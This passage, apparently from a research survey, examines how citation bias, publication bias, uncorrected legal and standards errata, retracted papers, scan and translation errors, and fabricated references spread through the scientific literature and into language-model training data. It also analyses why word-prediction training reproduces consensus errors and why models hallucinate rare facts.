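Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains of references that link one paper to another. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. Path counts exaggerate the imbalance because paths multiply. For example, ten papers that cite a review of four experiments create 40 two-step paths. There were 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones, a ratio of about 30 to one. Paths are more useful for finding papers that many chains pass through. Four reviews by one research group,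 none of which reported new data on the claim, lay on 95% of the paths.

Greenberg named the distortions he found, including these:

| Distortion | What authors do | Example from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | Six critical papers received 6% of the citations to experiments |
| Amplification | Support the claim with papers that contain no data on it | Four reviews lay on 95% of all citation paths |
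| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, although it found no beta amyloid in three of five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | Deposits that "may represent early changes" became deposits that precede other damage |
| Dead end citation | Cite papers that do not address the claim | Nine of 37 citations for the idea that beta amyloid appears early |
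| Back door invention | Present short abstracts as full papers | Seven papers did this in 17 citations |

To see how much citation bias mattered, he simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. He ranked the papers by a method like the one search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The top ten papers in the real network all supported the claim, but in the simulation five of the six critical papers became authorities as well.

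Greenberg suggests several reasons for the bias. A negative result gives authors little to write about afterwards. Agreeing with the prevailing view may also make it easier to publish and win grants. He found citation bias or invented facts in eight of nine funded grant proposals he obtained. Ordinary forgetting can have the same effect. In her lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop says she used to cite three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two she left out a fourth with very different results, although she knew it well and had worked with its authors.

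Greenberg examined why people believed the claim, and did no experiments on whether it is true. He classified most of the statements himself, though a second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data. Others have since found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network around 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, in which an article questioning the operation's benefit received only two citations. The bias was weaker in research on the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Papers that concluded it was harmful were only 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not, according to *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*.

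### When authors cite a critique as support

Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, looked at how later authors used three published critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people behave differently when they know someone is observing them. The effect takes its name from studies at a Western Electric factory in the 1920s and 1930s. According to the critiques, those studies provide little or no evidence for it.

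Of 613 articles that cited one of the critiques, 468 affirmed the effect, 105 were neutral or unclear, and 40 rejected it. That is almost 12 affirmations for every rejection, though the ratio ranged from about six to one for one critique to 34 to one for another. In 404 of the 468, the authors cited the critique as if it supported the effect. Letrud and Hernes think many of these authors had either not read the critique or not understood it.

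They also point out that counting citations misses some of a critique's successes. Researchers who find a critique convincing usually stop mentioning the effect, so they have no reason to cite the critique. Such researchers might even be the majority. But they leave no record of changing their minds, so a language model that learns from the literature would mostly see the researchers who were not convinced. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* notes that retracting a paper does not end approving citations either.

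Letrud and Hernes also suggest that the critiques may have increased the number of papers affirming the effect. Their data don't show this, because most of the researchers who affirmed it would probably have mentioned it anyway and cited something else. All three critiques also concern the same idea, which isn't clearly false. One critique is partly that the term is too vague to be useful. A researcher can accept that the factory data are weak and still reasonably worry that observation will affect an experiment, so the 468 affirmations can't all be counted as false.

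### How much contrary evidence do readers need?

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how a community accepts a claim. The paper calls a claim canonized once researchers take it for granted.

In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly. A test supports a false claim with probability α and fails to support a true one with probability β. Journals publish all positive results but only a share ρ of the negative ones. Readers know α and β but don't realise that negative results are missing.

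Each published positive result multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by (1 − β)/α, and each negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α), which is less than one. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, the factors are 12 and about 0.42.

Suppose researchers then test a false claim 100 times, with five positive results and 95 negative ones. If journals publish the five and only ten of the 95, readers' odds that the claim is true rise more than 40-fold. If journals publish 20 of the 95, the odds fall by a factor of about 130. Setting the average change in belief to zero gives the share at which a false claim starts to lose ground:

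ρ > α ln[(1 − β)/α] / ((1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β]).

For these error rates, the threshold is about 0.15. A false claim can also become accepted through a chance run of positive results. In simulations with the same error rates and a strict standard of proof, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim was likely to become accepted unless negative results were at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. True claims were nearly always accepted.

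The real share of positive results can be lower than the published share. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, only three were published as negative, and five were published as positive. These trials cover one class of drugs, and publication may be less selective elsewhere.

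Asking for more evidence before accepting a claim does not help below the threshold, because each new publication tends to push belief further in the wrong direction. P-hacking, which includes trying different analyses until one gives a positive result, raises the threshold by making the actual false positive rate higher than the stated one. With β = 0.2 and a stated α of 0.05, the threshold is about 9%. If the true α is 0.25 and readers still believe it is 0.05, the threshold rises to about 59%. But false claims are much less likely to be accepted in the model if negative results become easier to publish as belief grows. This may happen in practice, because a result that contradicts a well-known claim is surprising.

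In this model, negative results disappear because nobody publishes them. In Greenberg's network, journals published the six critical papers, but authors then did not cite them. The effect should be similar for readers who learn about experiments mainly from other papers. The model does not include copying, since each publication reports a new test. Readers who mistook repeated citations of one experiment for separate results would presumably become even more confident in a false claim.

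### Why these errors spread further than misprints

The most common misprint in the physics data appeared in fewer than 2% of the citations of the affected paper, whereas 72% of the papers citing the opioid letter cited it as evidence that addiction was rare. The comparison is rough, because many of those papers may have taken the claim from the letter's title rather than from one another. Still, a false claim differs from a wrong page number in several ways that would help it spread further.

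Authors who copy a reference mostly copy a correct one, so the correct version spreads along with the misprint. A finding that contradicts a popular claim doesn't spread along with the claim in this way, because it is usually in a different paper, which authors can leave out without making a visible mistake in the references they give.

Authors who drop the same qualification all end up with the same broader claim, whereas misprints take many forms. "Addiction is rare in hospital patients with no history of it" becomes "addiction is rare", however each author words it. The result is a coherent error even when some authors arrived at it independently. The shorter version is also easier to remember and to fit into an introduction.

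Finally, authors may want a misquoted finding to be true, whereas they have no reason to prefer page 118 to page 1181. Doctors with patients in pain had reason to hope that opioids were safe, and researchers studying a poorly understood muscle disease had reason to welcome a possible cause. Such hopes could lead many authors to make the same choice about what to cite without copying from one another. But the hopes are hard to measure, and none of these studies tested how much they mattered.

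These cases cannot show how often a false claim becomes the majority view, because researchers chose them when something already seemed to have gone wrong. Leung and colleagues picked a letter that was already notorious, and Letrud and Hernes looked for heavily cited critiques of a well-known idea. Greenberg chose his claim for its importance to patients and its wide acceptance, but he too studied only one. The surveys of quotation errors cover a much broader range of papers, but they measure how often authors misreport a source, not how often most authors who cite a source make the same mistake.

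## Do published errors survive in training data after they are corrected?

When an official body publishes a correction that gives the right wording, anyone can search a training corpus for both versions. Sébastien Gracia did this for EU law and internet standards in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (October 2026), and he also looked for retracted papers. The legal dataset he searched contained almost all the errors in uncorrected form, and language models often gave the uncorrected version when he asked about these errors. He could not show that the models had learned the uncorrected versions from that dataset.

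### Searching for both versions

When the EU finds a mistake in a published law, it issues a corrigendum, a notice that states the correct wording. The original publication stays available unchanged, although the EU's legal website also offers consolidated versions that include the corrections. Internet standards work in a similar way. They appear as numbered documents called RFCs, and their publisher keeps a public list of errata and marks some as verified.

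Gracia took his legal corrections from corrigenda that change only one language version of a law, in French, Italian or English. A program extracted the wording before and after each correction. Many of the errors are minor, but some change what the law or standard requires:

| Document | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive on working time in road transport (French) | Records kept for at least one year | At least two years |
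| EU directive on company reporting (Italian) | Average headcount equal to 500 | Average headcount above 500 |
| EU regulation on visa data (Italian) | The Commission keeps the records | The Management Authority keeps them |
| Internet standard RFC 1534 | A message type option has the number 51 | The number is 53 |

Gracia first searched EurlexResources, a collection of EU laws that forms part of a public corpus for training legal models. For 2,082 corrections, the collection contained the law and the search could distinguish the erroneous wording from the corrected one. In 1,989 of these cases (95.5%), it had the erroneous wording. The errors remained because the collection contains laws as first published, so nobody had to copy them from anyone else. Gracia found no corrigendum among the 337,204 documents he checked.

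In a random sample of 100 of these errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable category, and excluding it leaves 20. Of the 46, 21 came from laws still in force.

For the open web, Gracia searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public collections of web pages for training language models. For at least 124 of 1,764 French and Italian legal corrections (7.0%), he found a page that reproduced the wrong wording. About nine in ten of these were on sites outside the EU's own. For 60 of 2,321 verified errata in internet standards (2.6%), he found the wrong passage in pages crawled more than a month after someone had reported the error. That search covered only about 1/150 of the English FineWeb collection, so a full search would probably find more. But only two cases remain if the month is counted from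 each erratum's last update instead of the first report, mostly because the publisher updated many old entries when it moved its records in 2019.

The legal dataset's 95.5% is a share of passages that the dataset is known to contain. The web's 7.0% is a share of all the corrections Gracia looked for, and many of those passages may not appear on any page in the collection, right or wrong. So the 7.0% doesn't mean that 93% of web copies are correct. Among the 60 errors from internet standards, the corrected text also appeared in a later page for only two. Most of the passages would rarely appear in training data drawn from these pages, but where one of those 60 did appear, it would usually be only in the wrong version.

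### Retracted papers

Gracia compared the titles and years of 38,422 retracted papers with peS2o, the scientific part of an open training corpus called Dolma. He estimates that about 12,200 of them, or roughly one in three, are in the corpus. The share is nearly half in health and biology. He then checked 145 confirmed matches, and for 79% of them nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

Some of these 12,200 retracted papers may have reported true findings. The retraction notices list errors or unreliable results as a reason in 27% of cases, and fabricated or falsified data in 7%. Others list plagiarism or duplicate publication, and a plagiarised result may still be sound. Many notices concern manipulated peer review or paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers. These notices give little information about whether a particular claim is true.

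Authors also continue to cite retracted work. In a separate random sample of 397 retracted papers, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had only one such citation, while a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. Some citing authors may have submitted their papers before the retraction, since publication can take many months. Gracia tried to check how the citing papers used the retracted work but could confirm only 24 citations. None of those mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

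Even when a retraction is widely reported, a model may not connect it with the paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models that could not search the web, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. All the papers had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave each model the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether the journal had retracted it. The models' answers were wrongly "no" in 82%, 84% and 88% of cases.

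The models had some information about which papers had been retracted. All three correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, compared with an average of about 0.5 expected by chance. They also very rarely labelled a sound paper as retracted. But when they recognised a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. For example, one model explained that a journal had withdrawn a famous superconductivity paper because of fabricated data, but the retraction notice did not give that reason.

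Thelwall's test may have understated what the models had learned, because the prompt told them to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that the text provided did not mention a retraction. He also asked only about the status of each paper, so the percentages don't show how often a model would repeat the withdrawn finding. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives only one example of such repetition, in which a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, confidently restates a superseded claim.

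### What models answer about corrected passages

Gracia tested five models on the legal corrections with 59 questions whose answers differ between the published text and the corrected one. He gave the models no documents to consult. Three came from the French company Mistral, one was a version of Meta's Llama and one was a version of Alibaba's Qwen. None was among the strongest models of late 2026.

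Most of the 295 answers matched neither the erroneous nor the corrected version, and only one was a form of "I don't know." Of the 127 that matched one version, 57 (45%) matched the erroneous one. The uncertainty range is wide, from 31% to 60%, because there were few questions. The models gave the erroneous version more often for corrections to the scope of a rule (53%) than for other corrections (32%), and larger models did not do visibly better than smaller ones.

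The models weren't guessing independently, although the rate of 45% is close to what a coin toss would give. On three questions, all five gave the erroneous version. One of these errors was that a certain test is not mandatory for plastics that touch food, when the corrected text says it is. On six other questions, all five gave the corrected version. Independent guesses would almost never agree so often. The models may have learned from the same texts, or one wording may have been more plausible. The models weren't asked about passages that had never needed correction, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

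#### The effect of a label

Gracia then showed the same models both wordings side by side and asked which one was correct and applied. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, under three conditions. Without further information, the models chose the corrected wording 53.4% of the time. Giving them the name of the law and the location of the passage made no difference.

The four larger models picked the second wording in 82–95% of cases. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the second wording would be right exactly half the time, which explains most of the result. The four models chose the same wording in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs.

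In the third condition, each wording had a date and a label that identified it as the original text or the corrigendum. The four larger models chose the corrected wording 99–100% of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time. This was an easy test because the label largely gave away the answer. Still, it shows that the larger models could use a corrigendum label correctly but could not tell from the wording alone which version was which. Gracia did not test the separate intervention of adding labels to training documents.

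#### A null result on the cause

If training on uncorrected laws teaches a model their errors, that model should favour the erroneous wordings more than a similar model that was not trained on those laws. Gracia compared a legal model trained on the corpus that contains EurlexResources with the general model its developers had built it from. Both models predict missing words in a passage, whereas a chatbot continues a text. For 1,602 pairs of erroneous and corrected wordings, he measured which version each model assigned the higher probability.

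He had predicted that the legal model would favour the error at least five percentage points more often, but it did so in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model. That difference could easily be due to chance. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so the result doesn't rule out an effect in the chatbots, but the link between the dataset and the wrong answers remains a guess.

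### How far the study can be trusted

Gracia wrote down the question, method and expected result of each step before carrying it out, and used a public timestamp to prove when he did so. In three steps the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to rely on his own logs for those steps. He also reports the predictions he got wrong and six failed quality controls.

In one of those controls, he checked 30 results from the search behind the 95.5% figure, and only 24 were right. He changed the search rule after seeing the mistakes, and a new sample of 30 had no errors. He dropped his first attempt to measure copying on the web after it failed twice, and counted confirmed copies instead.

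A larger weakness is that one AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did nearly all of the reading. It classified the corrections, wrote the questions and judged the answers, and further sessions of the same model checked its work. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review how serious the errors were, but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead. A law student checked the published legal examples and six of the model answers. Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which sells knowledge tools to businesses and developed the study's measuring instrument. He funded the work himself and has a commercial interest in showing that models give outdated answers.

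The count from the legal dataset is the most trustworthy result, because it follows from how the dataset was built and others can repeat the search. The result on labels is also strong, since the difference is large. The 45% figure deserves much less confidence because it comes from 59 questions that the same AI model wrote and judged.

### Why an outdated text differs from a popular myth

Someone who doubts the claim that addiction is rare among patients on opioids can open the 1980 letter and see that it was about people in hospital. Checking the original publication doesn't help in the same way when a law has been corrected, because the original contains the same wrong number that the model gave. Only the corrigendum or the consolidated version shows that the number no longer applies.

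A myth becomes common only if many people repeat it, but an uncorrected passage can be the only version in a corpus because the person who assembled the corpus downloaded the original documents and not the notices. The uncorrected passage is a coherent error from the start, because every copy has the same wording, but there may be very few copies. Gracia's results are therefore good evidence that corrections often fail to reach training data, but only indirect evidence about what a model does with a falsehood that hundreds of authors have repeated.

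### A phrase from a bad scan

Some errors begin when software misreads a page. In 2022 a Russian chemist who investigates scientific fraud under a pseudonym noticed that a paper mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that another investigator, Alexander Magazinov, traced the phrase to a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" ended a line in the left column, directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that read across both columns would have joined them.

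Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found the same fault in the scans of two papers from the 1950s. They also describe a second origin in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, where the phrase probably came from mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, so mistranslation explains the later papers more naturally than an old scan does. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, one of which had been retracted. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later corrected it.

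Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The test shows that some models had learned the phrase well enough to produce it after text from the original papers, but not how often they would use it in ordinary scientific writing.

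Snoswell and colleagues inferred from what is known about the models' training data that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. In support of this, GPT-3 was trained on data from Common Crawl and the two earlier models were not. But GPT-3 is also more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and a larger model can memorise rarer phrases. Magazinov suspects that AI tools then put the phrase into the papers of the 2020s, but nobody has shown this. GPT-3 cannot have contributed to the papers from 2017 and 2019, which predate it.

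### Invented references that return to the literature

Language models also create errors that later models could learn. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University looked for invented references in about 2.5 million open-access medical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with invented references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

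Smaller counts in computing show the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent of the three. Denny and colleagues found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of one computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

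Estimates of how common invented references are depend heavily on the method. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,140 for August 2025 alone in the medical archive that Topaz's team searched, twice what that team found in more than three years. Topaz's count is probably too low. Practical Neurology notes that the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, which many invented articles would lack, and did not estimate how many cases it missed. Zhao's estimate is based on the rise in untraceable titles since chatbots appeared, so anything else that made titles harder to trace over the same period could inflate it.

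Automated checks can greatly overcount invented references. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects his earlier claim that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. His program had garbled many of them while reading PDF files. When he checked the surveys' source files instead, he found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%, and 11 of those were in two papers. Zhao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by subtracting the rate of untraceable references in papers from before chatbots, since a constant share of garbled references would cancel out.

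#### Do other authors cite the inventions?

The University of Eastern Finland reports that authors have already cited some of the invented references again, and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments, but it gives no number. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the papers containing invented references continue to attract citations without any warning. Citing such a paper does not necessarily repeat its false references. Journals had corrected or retracted fewer than 2% of the affected papers when the team checked.

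The growing number of non-existent works listed in Google Scholar is weaker evidence of copying than it appears. Zhao and colleagues counted these entries regardless of how many papers mentioned them, according to their supplement, and Google Scholar may create an entry from the first paper to cite a work. Their main estimate would miss the invented titles that other authors had copied most, because it treats an untraceable title as real once at least three records mention it.

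Individual cases show that a false reference can spread widely. Xu and colleagues found a wrong title for AugMix, a well-known machine learning paper, in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar lists 220 citations under that title. The error may come from a button on the reviewing website OpenReview that supplies a ready-made reference with the wrong title. If so, many of the citing authors never copied from one another. Aaron Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, but they appeared in such poor outlets that Tay isn't sure the dates are right.

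Both Zhao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues warn that future models may learn invented references from the papers that contain them, but neither team tested this. Tay thinks it is unlikely because any one invented reference makes up a tiny fraction of the training data. Rarity alone may not prevent it, since a model seems to have learned the nonsense phrase about microscopy from very few documents. However, the model produced that phrase when prompted with a passage from the original papers, and someone who asks a chatbot for sources on a topic gives it no such cue. Tay suggests checking whether models produce known invented references more often than those references occur in the literature, and he knows of no study that has done so.

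## When does word-prediction training favour the common error over the truth?

Tay's proposed test uses frequency matching as its baseline. Whether a model that matches frequencies states a falsehood depends largely on whether the wrong texts agree with one another. A bare majority of texts repeating the same error can make it the model's answer every time, but if the wrong texts make different errors, the truth can be the most likely answer even when well under half of the texts state it.

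### What the training loss rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower a single number, the cross-entropy loss. For each piece of text x, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p̂(x) that the model gave it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the average over the training text as

L = E[−log p̂(x)],

where E stands for the average. The loss is zero where the model was certain of the text that came, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Confident mistakes are therefore very expensive.

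Suppose many sentences in the corpus begin the same way and then give different versions of a claim, with version i following in a share qᵢ of cases. A model that cannot tell these cases apart has to give version i the same probability pᵢ every time. Its average loss is then

L = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The first sum on the right depends only on the text, so the model can't change it. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when every pᵢ equals qᵢ. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

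If 60 texts in 100 give the same false date and the other 40 give the true one, a model that assigns 60% probability to the false date and 40% to the true date has an average loss of 0.67, using natural logarithms. A model that assigned 99% to the true date would have a loss of 2.77, which is worse than the 1.85 for a model that assigned 99% to the false date.

Real training only approaches this minimum, but Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect it to come close. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements it rates as likely, multiplying those probabilities by a constant would lower the loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. The result is a form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated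 after pretraining and less so after post-training with reinforcement learning.

Word-prediction training favours calibration to the text, which is the same as calibration to the truth only if the text is right. Kalai and colleagues assume that it is. If most sources on a point repeat the same error, a model that matched the corpus perfectly would repeat it with high confidence.

### From shares to answers

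A chatbot has to turn these probabilities into an answer. One method, sampling, picks an answer at random according to the probabilities, so a version with a 60% share comes out about 60% of the time. Another, greedy decoding, always takes the likeliest option, which turns 60% into 100%. Suppose 40 texts state the truth and 60 are wrong. The wrong texts might scatter evenly over six versions or all copy the same one:

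| | Six false versions | One copied version |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that state the truth | 40 | 40 |
| Texts that state the commonest falsehood | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong answers with sampling | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong answers with greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

The model has learned the truth equally well in both columns, giving it a probability of 40% in each. A setting called temperature allows anything between the two methods. At 0.5, for example, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The true answer then comes out 73% of the time against six scattered falsehoods, but only 31% against the copied one.

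An error can become the most likely answer even if the wrong texts don't all agree. If a share E of the texts is wrong and a share c of those repeat the same error, that error is the most likely answer when cE > 1 − E. This means more than two thirds of the wrong texts must repeat the same error if 60% of all the texts are wrong, but just over a quarter is enough if 80% are wrong.

Scattered errors can also lead a model to a wrong answer if they start with the same token, because the model produces one token at a time. Suppose the true year is 1962, the six false years run from 1951 to 1956, and the model writes the first three digits as one token. "195" then has a probability of 60% and "196" has 40%, so greedy decoding starts with "195" and produces a wrong year, even though 1962 is the most common year in the texts.

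Simkin and Roychowdhury found misprints in about 5% of citations. A model that sampled in those proportions would produce a misprint about one time in 20, while greedy decoding would produce the correct reference every time. In contrast, about 72% of the 608 papers that cited the 1980 opioid letter used it as evidence that addiction is rare. Even if all the others had stated the opposite in identical words, greedy decoding would repeat the claim that addiction is rare every time. But this applies to text about the letter. If someone asks a chatbot whether opioids are addictive, the answer will draw on much more than those papers, including years of reporting on the opioid crisis.

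### Models trained on right and wrong answers

Konstantin Krestnikov tested how closely models follow these shares by training them from scratch on text in which he controlled how often each answer appeared. The main corpus in the revised version of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* has 5,000 mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice with its steps written out, solved once correctly and once incorrectly.

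In one version of the corpus, the errors were unrelated. One wrong solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11, and the next would contain a different mistake. In the other version, the errors were coherent because every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as treating a(b + c) as ab + c.

Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution his error-making program could have written, about 12 per problem for scattered errors:

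share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)].

Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. The last column of the table below gives a more common measure, the percentage of problems for which the model rated the correct solution above one particular wrong one.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, scattered errors | Correct share, coherent error | Pairs won by the correct solution, scattered errors |
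|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

The 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solutions when the errors were scattered, nine points more than their frequency explains. On a second corpus, where a different program made the errors, the figure was 59.4%. When the errors were coherent, the correct solutions had no such advantage at any model size. Their share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

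Small models spread some probability over solutions that were not in their training data, so the low scores of the smaller models with scattered errors don't show a preference for mistakes. When Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus with no errors, the correct solutions had 99.7% of the probability at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

He also let the models write out their own solutions by greedy decoding. Models trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of the test problems at 86 million parameters, against 35.5% for models trained with coherent errors. The gap was similar at 12 million parameters, where the probability share had not favoured the truth. This fits the example of 40 true texts and 60 false ones. When the false probability is split among many errors, the correct answer can be the most likely one even if the errors are more likely in total.

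#### When the errors outnumber the truth

The smallest model tended to follow the majority when Krestnikov made the coherent error more common than the correct solution. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, in 85% when 70% were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. These percentages are shares of pairs, not the probabilities the model assigned to false solutions. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would prefer the false solution in every pair once most solutions were false, so the smallest model followed the majority only imperfectly.

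Scattered errors did not overwhelm the truth in the same way. With four different random errors for every correct solution in the training data, a model that matched those frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability. Models with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%.

Krestnikov repeated part of the experiment on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, altering half of the training text by replacing names consistently, so that France always became Japan, for instance. The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs. In ordinary prose too, then, they preferred consistent substitutions about as often as the truth.

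#### Why comparing two answers misleads

Most experiments on contradictory training text test whether a model rates a right answer above a single wrong one. This exaggerates the model's preference for the truth when errors are scattered. Suppose half of the text is correct and the other half is spread evenly over ten false versions. A model that only matches frequencies gives the truth 50% and each false version 5%, so the truth wins every comparison. In Krestnikov's largest main model, the correct solution won 87.4% of pairs, 37 points above chance, but the full count put its advantage at nine points.

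In the first version of his paper, he relied on such comparisons to argue that training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress, meaning the model can describe it with less information. Models should therefore reject complicated false systems more strongly than simple ones. Two of his experiments then undermined this argument. In the first, he replaced one false rule with two and chose between them at random for each problem. The correct solution won 79% of pairs instead of 47%, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

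In the second experiment, he made a single false rule more complicated by raising the number of constants it used from one to 64. The correct share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one false answer in the corpus, but this was because the models had become less certain which false answer to expect. The correct share fell to 51.3% when measured against every answer the rule could have given.

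Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. He also withdrew the claims that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance and that models of every size prefer the truth. The same objection does not apply to the results for coherent errors at ratios such as 40 to 60, because a single false version cannot split its probability, but those results come only from the smallest model.

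#### The exception, and the limits of small models

The simplest false rule in the second experiment, which used a single constant, is an exception. Although the error is coherent, the models gave the correct answer 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the other steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps correct multiplications elsewhere in the same solutions made the false one less probable, but that is a guess.

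Another test suggests that it matters whether a model can predict the error from the question. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share of correct answers was about 55–57% when the false answer was unpredictable and 43–45% when a digit in the problem determined the false answer. Even then, the correct answer was usually more probable than that false one, and the lower share may only mean that the models were less sure of the correct answer. If predictability does matter, a model can easily learn a copied error, because the topic alone predicts which false version will follow.

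The largest of these models had about three billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots, and almost all the text was artificial mathematics. Models may also favour the truth more in mathematics than in other subjects, because a correct rule helps with thousands of problems, whereas the true date of an experiment helps with almost nothing else. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. His results are good evidence that word prediction has no general tendency to filter out a consistent falsehood. The nine-point advantage over scattered errors is less certain because it varied with the size and design of the model.

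### False answers from error-free text

A language model can produce a falsehood even if that falsehood is uncommon in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even when every sentence in the corpus is true, as long as some of the facts are rare. Their proof uses the fact that any language model can classify statements if those it gives more than a certain probability are counted as true. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate when classifying an equal mix of true statements and random errors.

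Spelling follows patterns, so the judge can do well on it. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the judge can only guess unless the date was in the corpus. For arbitrary facts like this, the result becomes

error rate ≥ s − δ − small terms,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The idea comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. If many of the things in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably many others that have not turned up at all.

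Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate this with a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts appear only once. A pretrained model should then get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, but it will rarely be wrong about the capitals of countries, which the corpus repeats many times. An assistant can still avoid making things up by answering "I don't know", but it then no longer matches its training text.

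These errors should vary from one attempt to the next, unlike a consensus error. When Kalai's team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. The theorem doesn't cover consensus errors, because it assumes that the training text is true. Kalai's team mentions copied falsehoods only briefly in the 2025 paper, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and does not analyse them formally because it considers the point self-evident.

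Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction about rare facts. They generated sets of true statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the share of false statements produced by a simple model, which predicts each item from the one before it, rose from about zero to about 50%.

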